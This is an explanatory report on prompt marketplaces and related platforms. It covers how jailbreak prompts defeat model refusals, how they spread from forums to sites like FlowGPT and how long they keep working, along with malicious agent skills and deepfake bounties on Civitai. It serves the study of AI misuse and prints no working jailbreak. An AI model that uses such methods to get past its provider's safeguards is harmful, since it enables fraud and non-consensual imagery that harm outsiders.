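# Prompt marketplaces and other third-party platforms in AI misuse

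## What these platforms are and what they do

Prompt marketplaces are websites where people sell or share written instructions for AI models. They belong to a wider group of intermediaries, which are businesses and sites that operate between prompt writers, model developers and users. Some intermediaries host catalogues of prompts. Others let visitors chat with bots that strangers have set up, supply instructions to AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer), or resell access to a model that somebody else is paying for. Most of the material on ordinary platforms is mundane, such as prompts for logo designs, marketing copy and role-play characters. A small share helps people get output that a model's developer has tried to block, and intermediaries can make that material available to people who could not have written it themselves.

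### Prompts, system prompts and jailbreak prompts

A prompt is the text a person types to tell a model what to do. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Plan a three-day Vienna trip". People don't need to buy a prompt that simple, but wording affects results, and a prompt for complicated work may have to set out the context, the goal, the steps and the form of the answer. For such jobs, people often reuse someone else's prompt to avoid specifying everything from scratch (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*). Prompt marketplaces sell these ready-made prompts.

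A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that determines how a chatbot behaves. Whoever sets up the chatbot writes it once, and the model receives it before every conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts. Those for general-purpose products often ran to hundreds of lines, and many companies keep theirs confidential. Those for user-made, single-purpose chatbots were typically brief, so a chatbot listed in an online store may be little more than a short text with a name and a picture.

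A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model produce what its provider has trained or told it to refuse. The provider is the company that makes the model or offers it as a service, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Text alone can overcome a refusal because the model decides whether to refuse based on text. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests and may repeat the instruction in the system prompt. Neither step reliably erases what the model learned earlier or adds a fixed check, like a password. The model processes the provider's instructions and the user's words as one stream of text, and whether it refuses depends on all of it. Training covers many phrasings of a forbidden request but cannot cover them all, so some wording may still get the model to comply.

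Providers have other defences, such as filtering inputs and outputs and suspending accounts that break their rules. All this makes a working jailbreak prompt harder to find. Once somebody has found one, though, anyone can paste it in without understanding why it works, at least until the provider blocks it.

### One prompt's path through PromptBase

PromptBase is an ordinary, legitimate prompt marketplace. Ben Stokes, a developer who blogs as Tiny Projects, started it after he couldn't find a prompt online to correct spelling mistakes in scanned text and spent hours writing his own. When he announced the site in Tiny Projects' *Introducing PromptBase, my next tiny project!* (2022), it had two prompts for sale and gave sellers 80% of each sale. Eight weeks later it had 18 prompts, and he was checking every submission himself, as he wrote in Tiny Projects' *Reviewing Prompts* (2022).

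Part of the early appeal was that buying a prompt could save money. According to The Decoder's *A new online marketplace sells prompts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3*, each attempt with DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, cost about 13 cents, while prompts on the site started at $1.99. A $1.99 prompt therefore paid for itself if it saved about fifteen failed attempts.

By September 2026 PromptBase had more than 310,000 prompts, priced at $2.99 to $29.99 each, and over 500,000 users, according to figures Wang and colleagues took from the site. In April Stokes had put the number of users at almost half a million, in Tiny Projects' *Introducing Zoneless, my new project* (2026). The commission is still 20%. In February PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription meant to earn something from idle listings, which suggests that many prompts probably sell rarely or never. Subscribers pay $19 a month,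 or $14 on an annual plan, for ten downloads, and the prompt's author gets $1 for each.

Suppose a seller writes a template for customer-service emails, with blanks in square brackets for the company's name and the customer's problem. She submits it to PromptBase with four sample outputs and a filled-in copy. PromptBase's reviewers run the filled-in copy through the model and, if the result resembles her samples, put the template on sale. A buyer pays $10 through a payment company. PromptBase keeps $2, holds the other $8 for 72 hours, and then pays her through the payment company Stripe or in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

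The buyer receives the template, the samples, a guide by the author, a licence for commercial use, a money-back guarantee and PromptBase credits for running prompts on the site. The buyer can also paste the text into ChatGPT. In that case OpenAI, the model provider, receives a request from the buyer's account with nothing to show where the wording came from.

A buyer usually fills in the template to send a customer a polite reply about a late parcel. But the buyer could fill in the same template with a bank's name and a false story about a frozen account, and use it to defraud someone of money. This may not even require a jailbreak prompt. The victim has probably never heard of PromptBase, has no dealings with the template's author or the payment company, and cannot tell that the message came from a template.

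### Hosting, ranking, selling and running

Intermediaries perform up to four functions, and the differences between platforms come down largely to which ones they combine.

Hosting means storing an item and making it available. Ranking means deciding what visitors see first, which on a crowded site can determine whether they see an item at all. In Tiny Projects' *New Prompt Problems* (2022), Stokes described how a new prompt stayed in the "newest" row for three or four hours before later arrivals pushed it off the screen. The category pages listed prompts by all-time popularity, so after that a new prompt had almost no chance of being seen. His remedy was a "trending" section for new prompts with many views and sales.

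Selling means charging for an item or its use. Running means sending a prompt to a model for the user and returning the answer. PromptBase also runs prompts, since sellers there can turn them into apps. It presents these apps as a way for buyers to generate results without seeing the prompt.

What a platform can see and stop depends on its function. A platform that hosts an item can read it and take it down. One that sells items also has payment records and holds the payment for a few days. Only a platform that runs the prompt can see what the user typed into it and what the model returned. Once a buyer has copied a template from PromptBase into ChatGPT, OpenAI can see how the buyer uses it, but PromptBase cannot.

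AIPRM, a browser extension, distributes prompts but leaves OpenAI's service to run them. It adds a prompt library to the ChatGPT page, where users can search by usage and popularity, according to AIPRM's own listing. The community's prompts are free, while the company's "verified" ones require a paid plan, according to Upwork's *What Is AIPRM?*. Wang and colleagues report that it has more than two million users and only about 5,400 prompts, so its library is a small fraction of the size of PromptBase's, though its audience is about four times as large.

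FlowGPT, now Emochi, is closer to a social network. It opened in February 2023 as a community for sharing prompts and grew to host more than 100,000 chatbots. In *FlowGPT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a site that recommended bots to each visitor, let people chat with them immediately, and sold virtual tokens for access to some of them.

The GPT Store and Poe are chatbot stores, which list user-made chatbots and run them on a provider's model. OpenAI both owns the GPT Store and provides its models. Poe, which belongs to the question-and-answer site Quora, offers bots on models from several providers. Civitai is a site for sharing image-generating models and the pictures people make with them. ClawHub is a public registry of agent skills, which are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a task. Access resellers sell the use of someone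 else's model, often through stolen accounts or with a jailbreak prompt built in.

| Platform | Hosts | Ranks | Sells | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase | Yes | Yes | Yes: single prompts and a subscription | Yes, if the buyer chooses |
| AIPRM | Yes | Yes | Partly: paid plans, not single prompts | No: ChatGPT does |
| FlowGPT (now Emochi), as of 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes: tokens for some chatbots | Yes |
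| GPT Store | Yes | Yes | Indirectly: ChatGPT subscriptions | Yes, on OpenAI's own models |
| Poe | Yes | Yes | Yes: subscriptions and usage credits | Yes, on several providers' models |
| Civitai | Yes | Yes | Yes: site credits | Yes |
| ClawHub | Yes | Yes | No | No: the user's agent does |
| Access resellers | Usually no public catalogue | No | Yes | Yes, by passing requests to a model |

### What PromptBase checks and refuses

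PromptBase's *Prompt Submission Guidelines* list twenty reasons reviewers can decline a prompt, seventeen of which concern quality, originality or proof of authorship. A submission must be a reusable template in English, and it can't be so simple that a buyer could guess it from the title. It also can't be too narrow. For example, a prompt for 3D doctor animals with moustaches combines too many ideas, and the company prefers one for 3D animals with jobs. Sample images must be raw output, without cropping or filters. Software compares each submission with the prompts already on sale to catch people who relist other sellers' work, and for certain models, sellers must supply a link proving that they generated the sample themselves. After customer complaints, PromptBase recently added a rule excluding prompts that sellers appear to have mass-produced with AI.

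The other three reasons concern content. PromptBase declines "unsafe" prompts, meaning any that could cause harm, and its examples are chatbot prompts that offer medical advice and prompts that promote illegal activity. It also declines prompts that circumvent the rules of the model's creator, which covers jailbreak prompts. Finally, it declines sexual or otherwise explicit material. PromptBase says payment processors such as Stripe have strict policies on such sales, and it prefers to err on the side of caution to stay in good standing with them. Payment processors therefore influence which prompts the site carries, even though they never look at the prompts. Stokes built a payout system called Zoneless, which 73% of creators on the site now prefer to Stripe, but it replaces only the payments to sellers, so PromptBase still depends on a processor to handle buyers' cards.

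These rules are sensible as written, but how much they catch is harder to judge because the guidelines contain no figures on refusals or on bad prompts that slipped past. The test run mainly checks whether a prompt reliably does what its seller promised. A good jailbreak prompt does, so rejecting it depends on the reviewer recognising it as a jailbreak. The seller also chooses the test example, and a reviewer who sees the email template filled in with a parcel company's name learns little about what it would produce with a bank's.

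PromptBase grew from 18 prompts in July 2022 to 310,000 in September 2026, or roughly 200 new listings a day, not counting rejected submissions. In 2022, when staff checked every prompt by hand, The Decoder expected control to become harder as the company grew. PromptBase still promises that its team tests every prompt, but the size of that team is unclear. In *Zoneless*, a product announcement signed "Ben", Stokes wrote that he had been "solo bootstrapping" the business. On plagiarism, the company concedes that it cannot check the source of every submission and may have to remove prompts after approving them.

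Edits made after approval also need checking. At first, sellers couldn't edit a prompt once it went live. When Stokes began to allow edits, he worried that an update might not work or might make the description misleading, so he added what Tiny Projects' *Prompt Editing* (2022) calls a "micro review" for changes to the title, text or images.

### Harm to outsiders and harm to the buyer

When a buyer uses a working item to make a model write a fraudulent email, the victim is someone outside the sale. In other cases the buyer is the victim, because the item is fake or malicious. A fake may be a prompt that does nothing like what its page shows, or one that the seller copied from a free forum. A malicious item harms the person who installs it. Agent skills are the main worry here, since an agent can act on its owner's files and accounts. Wang and colleagues cite large-scale measurements that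 found numerous malicious skills in public registries.

Marketplaces have a commercial reason to deal with fakes, because disappointed buyers complain, leave bad ratings and ask for refunds. PromptBase addresses this with a guarantee, test runs and public reviews. Marketplaces get no such feedback when a prompt is used to harm outsiders. A buyer whose jailbreak prompt worked has no reason to complain, and the person he went on to defraud has no account on the site to leave a review. Victims of malicious skills are users of the platform and could complain, but they may not notice the harm for a long time, if ever.

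A jailbreak prompt can both enable misuse of a model and harm the person who buys it. The Decoder noted in 2022 that providers may warn or suspend users whose prompts break their rules, so the buyer may lose their account as well as the money they paid.

Most listings do neither. PromptBase's best-selling category is "unique styles", mainly prompts for a distinctive look in images or video, and its guidelines give food advertising photography and line icons as examples for sellers to follow. On December 22, 2023, Li and colleagues collected the first 15 chatbots displayed in each of FlowGPT's 11 categories, 165 in all. They classified 53 as entertainment, most of them role-playing games, and 41 as workplace tools, such as code generators and résumé editors. Four gave health advice, including one that offered to diagnose symptoms. PromptBase would refuse a prompt like that as unsafe, although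 its author may only have meant to help.

Another 15 had no particular subject, and many of these advertised that they could get around the limits of commercial models. Even if all 15 did, they would make up only one in eleven of the chatbots sampled. The sample came from FlowGPT's front page, so it better represents what visitors were shown than the other hundred thousand bots. The researchers recorded what the bots claimed to do but did not measure whether the jailbreaks worked. Still, visitors could find these bots without searching, because they were on the homepage with the games and résumé editors, under descriptions such as "unfiltered" and "jailbreak".

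## How jailbreak prompts moved from forums to prompt sites

Before FlowGPT became a major source of jailbreak prompts in the autumn of 2023, people shared them mainly on Reddit forums and Discord servers. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed record of the change. It covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out, and December 2023, including 1,405 classed as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 had posted at least one jailbreak.

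The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. The websites were FlowGPT, AIPRM and JailbreakChat. JailbreakChat carried only jailbreaks. Alex Albert set it up in early 2023 to gather prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own, according to Fortune (2023). Visitors could add prompts and vote on how well they worked.

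### How the researchers identified jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues identified jailbreak prompts largely by the labels that users had given their own posts, and the rule for doing so differed from source to source. They did not run all 15,140 prompts to see which ones got past a model's refusals.

| Source | Prompts | Jailbreaks | What counted as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums | 1,055 | 425 | Posts labelled "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and everything in r/ChatGPTJailbreak |
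| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 | Posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass" |
| FlowGPT | 8,754 | 405 | Prompts tagged "jailbreak" |
| AIPRM | 3,930 | 25 | The word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text |
| JailbreakChat | 79 | 79 | Everything on the site |
| Two public datasets | 216 | 2 | The judgement of two of the researchers |

This method misses any jailbreak whose author didn't call it one, and an author who expects moderators to search for the word has a good reason to leave it out. It can also count prompts that are labeled as jailbreaks but aren't. As a check, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement), but that figure measures how consistent the three were, not how often the users' tags were right.

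The overall share of jailbreaks, 9.3%, is also a poor measure of how common they were online, because it depends on which sources the researchers chose. They took only posts with a jailbreak label from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three Reddit forums, so all 176 prompts from there are jailbreaks.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, encountered the labelling problem when they tried to use the collection to train a jailbreak detector. They wanted only general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning text that a user can combine with any forbidden request. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks and kept about 900. Another 1,036 were role-play scenarios, often long stories written to get explicit content out of a weakly guarded model. All of these scenarios came from FlowGPT.

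Their starting set was larger than the 1,405 prompts in the original paper, so the proportions don't carry over exactly. A role-play written for a single purpose may also get a model to break its provider's rules. But much of what FlowGPT's users tagged "jailbreak" was probably explicit fiction, which is of little use to someone who wants help with fraud.

### Why FlowGPT had more than AIPRM

On FlowGPT, 405 of 8,754 prompts (4.6%) were jailbreaks, compared with 25 of 3,930 (0.6%) on AIPRM. The gap was similar among the accounts that uploaded prompts. On FlowGPT, 254 of 3,505 accounts (7.2%) had posted a jailbreak, compared with 23 of 2,777 (0.8%) on AIPRM.

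Some of this difference probably comes from how the prompts were collected. FlowGPT had a tag that authors could use to label their jailbreaks, while on AIPRM the researchers had to search for a word that the author may never have used. The role-play scenarios also inflate FlowGPT's count. In addition, the AIPRM prompts cover only January to June 2023, while the FlowGPT prompts continue to December and include the months when jailbreaks on websites were most prominent.

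Only extensive mislabelling could explain the whole gap. At AIPRM's rate, FlowGPT would have had about 56 jailbreaks, so roughly 350 of its 405 tags would have to be wrong, or AIPRM's library would have to contain nearly 160 jailbreaks that never used the word. Neither error is impossible, and the two could combine, but a real difference between the sites, though smaller than sevenfold, seems more likely than not.

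Differences between the sites suggest some possible reasons. Using a jailbreak through AIPRM put the user's own OpenAI account at risk, while FlowGPT ran the bots itself. FlowGPT's rankings and tips may also have encouraged authors to post this kind of material. The site offered models from other developers, some with weaker safeguards, but this is a limited explanation. Authors had to choose a model for each upload, and they chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for about 93% of the jailbreaks.

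### Who posted them

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 (79%) posted only one, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the activity was mostly the work of amateurs. The prompts varied in quality as a result, and the comments under these posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for over 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. If no two accounts posted the same prompts, these 3.5% of accounts contributed about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. The most prolific, a Discord account, posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. Its owner started with GPT-3.5 and quickly adapted the prompts to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These are counts of accounts rather than people, so someone who used a different name on each platform would look like several occasional posters.

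### From Reddit and Discord to websites

To trace how prompts travelled, the researchers grouped those with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers attribute the difference to people copying and adapting prompts that others have found to work, while the rest soon disappear.

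The most widespread family of jailbreak prompts first appeared on January 8, 2023, in r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum for sharing prompts of all kinds. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. This delay is consistent with sites such as JailbreakChat drawing on forum posts.

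Some Discord users tried to slow the spread of jailbreak prompts. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and its users had asked others in the comments to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The researchers found the study's six Discord servers through a public directory, so more secretive groups would not be in the data.

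Through August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied about three quarters or more. The totals for the whole period were fairly even, with 425 prompts from Reddit, 469 from Discord and 509 from websites.

From September onwards, FlowGPT was the only website with any prompts, because JailbreakChat had stopped updating after May and the AIPRM data ended in June. The researchers therefore measured the rise of one site rather than of websites in general, and part of that rise may have been the role-play scenarios that Piet and colleagues later discarded. Two of the larger families appeared only on FlowGPT, so by then its users were writing jailbreaks as well as copying them from forums.

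Shen and colleagues attribute the move to users packaging jailbreak prompts with models and releasing them as services on prompt sites. Forums increasingly served to promote these services. A visitor to FlowGPT could open the bot and start typing, whereas a Reddit user had to copy the prompt into ChatGPT, where it might no longer work. The researchers reported their findings to FlowGPT, whose security team opened an investigation.

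### Where people share jailbreaks now

Reddit's main jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, kept growing after 2023. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and about 141,000 by May 2025 (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, *Dark LLMs*, 2025). Reddit banned it that December (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The notice on the page cited only Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, and gave no specific reason. Since January 15, 2026, the social network X's terms of service have forbidden jailbreaking and other prompting meant to override safety controls.

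Discord has remained an important source of jailbreak prompts. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, X and the code-sharing site GitHub from January to May 2025 and collected 198 prompts and techniques for getting around models' safeguards. About 43% first appeared on Discord.

In a more recent IT Brew article, *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, said that jailbreaking was once a niche interest and now has a division of labour across platforms. He said people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. He also said they promote jailbreaks on X, often with links to Discord, but called this a subjective impression rather than a finding from data.

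Other reports are consistent with this, although several come from companies that sell protection against such threats. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages, and in conversations resembling a marketplace. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox quoted a single anonymous user of Exploit, a criminal forum, who claimed that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found less commercial sharing among "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary laws don't bind them. They used X and Telegram to exchange prompts and work out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots.

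None of these studies counts jailbreaks on FlowGPT or any other prompt site, so they don't show whether the shift of late 2023 lasted. But they make it doubtful that prompt sites replaced forums and chat groups. Discord was still a leading source of new jailbreaks in 2025, and much of the selling seems to have moved to Telegram, where buyers and sellers can deal in private.

### How long a public jailbreak lasts

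A jailbreak prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. To find out how long jailbreak prompts kept working, rather than how long they stayed online, the researchers tested 55 prompts, five from each of the eleven largest families, on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. They asked 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware to legal advice, and counted how often the model gave a real answer.

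Without any jailbreak, the March 2023 version answered 41% of the questions, mostly because it would discuss subjects like law and finance. With the jailbreaks it answered 69%, and the June version answered 67%. In November the rate fell to 10%, well below the rate without a jailbreak. When the researchers added a harmless question, such as "What is 1 + 1?", to prompts that had stopped working, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves.

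Well-known prompts therefore worked for at least three months, and most stopped working within about eight. But three of 129 obscure prompts, sampled from the smaller families, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that jailbreak prompts last a much shorter time, at least those that criminals share. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They report that jailbreaks have been hard to find there since late 2024, and that the ones that do appear usually work for a few days to a week. These findings rely on what forum users say, and users may give up on a prompt that still works on another model.

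In 2025, Fire and colleagues tested a jailbreak method that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many of the leading models were still vulnerable to it. After they developed it further, it worked on nearly all the models they tried. When they reported this, several providers didn't reply, and others said that such flaws fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws.

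The two results are compatible if a method lasts longer than any particular wording of it. A provider can block a popular prompt within days, while the idea behind it stays in use in new versions and on other companies' models. The 2023 prompts changed in roughly this way. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and found that the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, so most later prompts still looked much like earlier ones. They partly simulated which prompts were in use each day from votes on JailbreakChat, so the figures are a rough guide to real traffic.

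Success on one model also doesn't reliably predict success on another. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 items on nine commercial models and found only limited transfer between models. Sellers and posters have little reason to mention any of this. Stevens found a post on the criminal forum DarkForums still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023.

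## How ranking and payment reward rule-breaking content

Prompt sites rank items mostly by how much visitors use and like them. Those measures don't account for harm to anyone else, so a bot that produces what ChatGPT refuses to produce can rise in the same rankings as a résumé editor. It may even rise faster, without anyone at the platform intending it.

### From a refused request to the front page

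Suppose an author uploads two chatbots to a site like FlowGPT, one that edits résumés and one advertised as willing to write anything. The résumé editor competes with ChatGPT, which will do the job without a special prompt. The second bot competes only with others like it, because the large providers refuse its users' requests.

The first users of rule-breaking content are keen, so they come back often and vote for it. A trending list that counts recent views and votes then moves it up the homepage, where people who weren't looking for it see it. Some of them try it, which adds more views.

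How popular content makes money depends on how the site charges. A site with its own currency makes money when users buy tokens, whatever they then spend them on, and authors may receive some of those tokens as tips. A site that charges commission takes a share of each sale. PromptBase, for example, keeps $2 of a $10 purchase. Subscription revenue is less directly tied to popularity, but a bot that people can't find elsewhere gives them a reason to subscribe and to stay subscribed. A site that runs advertising earns more when people spend more time there. Other authors can see which bots do well and copy them, or fake the popularity, as happened with download counts on the skill registry ClawHub.

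Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, studied FlowGPT bots tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work), a label for sexual or violent material. They searched for the tag in May 2024 from four accounts, because the site personalised its results. After excluding some bots, including those with fewer than 1,000 conversations, they had 376 bots by 190 creators. These bots averaged about 70,000 conversations but 39 reviews, so very few conversations led to written feedback. Without a matching figure for ordinary bots, the average number of conversations can't show that the tag made a bot more popular.

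The tag may still have worked as an advertisement. When the researchers asked 279 role-play bots what they and the user could do together, 107 suggested only everyday activities or fiction without flirting. Some creators may have added the tag to attract visitors, while others may have built bots that became explicit only on request. Bots advertised as jailbroken made up about one in twenty of the 376, though Li and colleagues report 21 in one place and 15 in another.

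### FlowGPT's business and the turn to role-play

FlowGPT raised $10 million in February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding* (2024). Visitors could rate a bot with a thumbs up or down and donate to its developer, and the company planned to share revenue with authors. SiliconANGLE also cited a TechCrunch report that FlowGPT was struggling to moderate its bots. The company told TechCrunch it was consulting AI ethics experts.

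Li and colleagues (2024) found bots advertised as unfiltered or jailbroken on FlowGPT's homepage two months before the funding round. In its funding announcement, FlowGPT (2024) called itself the largest store of its kind. A start-up that sells investors on its size benefits from a bot that brings in visitors, even if the bot makes no money. FlowGPT planned to spend the new money on engineers and on product and operations staff. Some of the operations staff may have worked on moderation, but SiliconANGLE did not mention any plan to hire moderators.

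Variety's *AI Start-Up Kaon AI Raises $60 Million in Funding Round* (2026) lists both FlowGPT and Emochi, a role-play app, among the products of the company, now called Kaon AI. Emochi is the main product, with more than two million daily users who spend an average of 150 minutes a day on it, according to GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment*. The company's annualized revenue is $45 million. Even if all of that came from Emochi, it would be only about six cents per daily user per day, so the business depends on people staying for a long time.

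Chief executive Jay Dang told PYMNTS, in *Kaon Uses AI to Build a Different Video Story for Every Viewer*, that advertising pays for unlimited free use and that the company had built its own infrastructure instead of relying on outside AI providers. This infrastructure makes long sessions cheaper and probably makes it harder for a company like OpenAI to enforce its rules by cutting Kaon off. The move to role-play may have reduced the problem of bots that explain hacking, since a story app has little use for them. But it also gives the company a stronger reason to offer whatever keeps people talking, which can include explicit material.

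A site that enforces strict rules risks losing users to competitors. Character.AI, a large role-play site, restricted use by minors in 2025 after several lawsuits, and smaller sites tried to attract the users it lost. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Dennis Colley, who runs one of these sites, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs another with his wife, said that people who care only about money drop all safeguards, but also that stronger age checks would drive users away. The interviews cover four developers with small businesses, one of which had nearly 400 users and made about $100 a month, so they are better evidence of the temptation to relax safeguards than of how the whole industry behaves.

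### When it pays to keep a listing

A simple model captures the platform's choice. Let B be the income a platform expects from a listing over a year, p the chance that keeping it leads to a penalty, and L the size of the penalty. A platform that cares only about money keeps the listing as long as

B > p × L

In a hypothetical case, a listing brings in $200 a year and the penalty would be $10,000. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, the expected cost is $100, so the platform gains $100 by keeping the listing. At 3%, the expected cost is $300, so the platform loses $100. It breaks even at 2%.

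Tripling the penalty to $30,000 while leaving the chance at 1% would have the same effect in theory. In practice, a small company with $15,000 can't pay a $30,000 fine, and its owner may close the business instead. A higher chance of a moderate penalty is therefore more likely to influence small platforms than a small chance of a very large one.

The model also assumes that the platform already knows which listings are bad. Suppose finding one costs $150 in reviewers' time. In the 3% case, removing the listing saves the platform only $100, so it does better by not looking. A platform can therefore end up with many forbidden items even if it would delete any it found.

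Some penalties affect the whole site, so removing one listing hardly reduces the risk. Suppose forbidden content earns a site $50,000 a year, and losing card payments would cost it $600,000. If the content creates a 5% chance of that loss each year, the expected cost is $30,000. That is less than the content earns, so the site keeps all the forbidden content. At 10%, the expected cost is $60,000, and the site has reason to ban the whole category at once.

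Owners have other motives, including conscience and fear of prison, so the model won't predict every decision. But it is still useful for deciding what to look for on Civitai, where researchers have measured the demand and payment companies suddenly raised the cost of meeting it.

### Civitai's content bounties

Civitai, a site for image models, opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Civitai sells a currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar, which users can spend on generating images, tips or content bounties.

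To post a content bounty, a user describes the image or model they want, uploads example images and offers an amount of Buzz. Others submit entries, and the user pays one or more winners. Entrants therefore know what the customer wants and how much they will pay, whereas authors on an ordinary catalogue have to guess what people want from what is already popular. When Civitai introduced the feature, many requests were for likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, as 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*. At least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

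Ghosh and colleagues used automated browsers to save every public bounty page twice, once with explicit images blurred, which showed Civitai's rating for each image, and once unblurred, which gave the image's address. They kept the 4,847 bounties that they had saved both ways, dated October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. They call this a 14-month period, but it is more than 15 months. The data would not include bounties that Civitai had already deleted, so it may understate how many forbidden requests people made.

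The researchers classified 43% of bounties as not safe for work because Civitai had rated at least one of their example images R or higher. Adding bounties whose text asked for explicit material raised the share to 48%. The share rose over time and passed half of each week's requests by September 2024. These figures depend on the definition used, since an R rating can mean partial nudity or graphic violence. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged images in only 31% of the bounties with images.

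Most of this material followed Civitai's rules, which allowed adult content. The clearer rule-breaking involved deepfakes, meaning images of identifiable real people. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people throughout the period, and from August 2024 it also prohibited any bounty asking for a real person's likeness.

Ghosh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the bounties by theme, and one person then checked each suspected deepfake request. They confirmed 323, or 6.7% of all bounties, and 289 of these targeted women. Only 24 were classed as not safe for work, which is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit images, so the researchers searched those bounties by title and description alone and would have missed any request that paired innocent text with a recognisable face in the example image.

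The other 299 requests weren't necessarily harmless either. About 62% of all bounties asked for a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an image model a new subject, such as one person's face. Anyone who downloads a LoRA made from ordinary photographs can try to use it to make explicit pictures.

### Who posted the requests, and who got the warnings

To measure how far a few users dominated, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for income inequality. If n users each post xᵢ bounties, the coefficient is

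G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

G is 0 if everyone posts the same number of bounties and approaches 1 if one person in a large group posts them all. For example, if three users post one bounty each and a fourth posts five, G is 24 ÷ 64, or 0.375.

Among users who posted not-safe-for-work bounties, G was 0.37, and the most active fifth posted 49% of the bounties. For safe-for-work bounties, G was 0.41 and the top fifth's share was 53%. Deepfake requests were somewhat more concentrated, with a G of 0.45 and a top-fifth share of 56%. If Civitai had banned the most active fifth of deepfake requesters, 44% of the requests would have remained, even if none of the banned users returned under another name.

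Civitai put a notice on some bounties involving real people. The notice allowed only safe-for-work images and non-commercial use, even though the bounties were paid requests, and told the person depicted how to request removal. It appeared on 86% of the safe-for-work deepfake bounties but only 58% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. There were only 24 explicit bounties, so the gap comes down to ten missing notices, but Civitai's own policy prohibited all 24. Requests for real people continued after the August 2024 ban, and Ghosh and colleagues still found both explicit and non-explicit ones on the site when they wrote their paper.

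Explicit bounties paid an average of $6.00, not much more than the $5.30 average for other bounties. Together they totaled about $27,000. Some requesters mentioned paying people outside the system, so the true amount was higher, but the bounties themselves can't have earned Civitai much.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

The catalogue of finished models was much larger than the bounty board. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used Civitai's data interface to collect every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. An initial check suggested that they were almost always meant to produce photorealistic images of real people. The count would miss untagged models, and download totals don't measure how many images people made or how many were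 sexual.

Uploading was more concentrated than requesting. Of 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had shared a single model. The rest averaged more than 23 each, and one account had uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some uploaders said they had needed only about 20 pictures to make a model.

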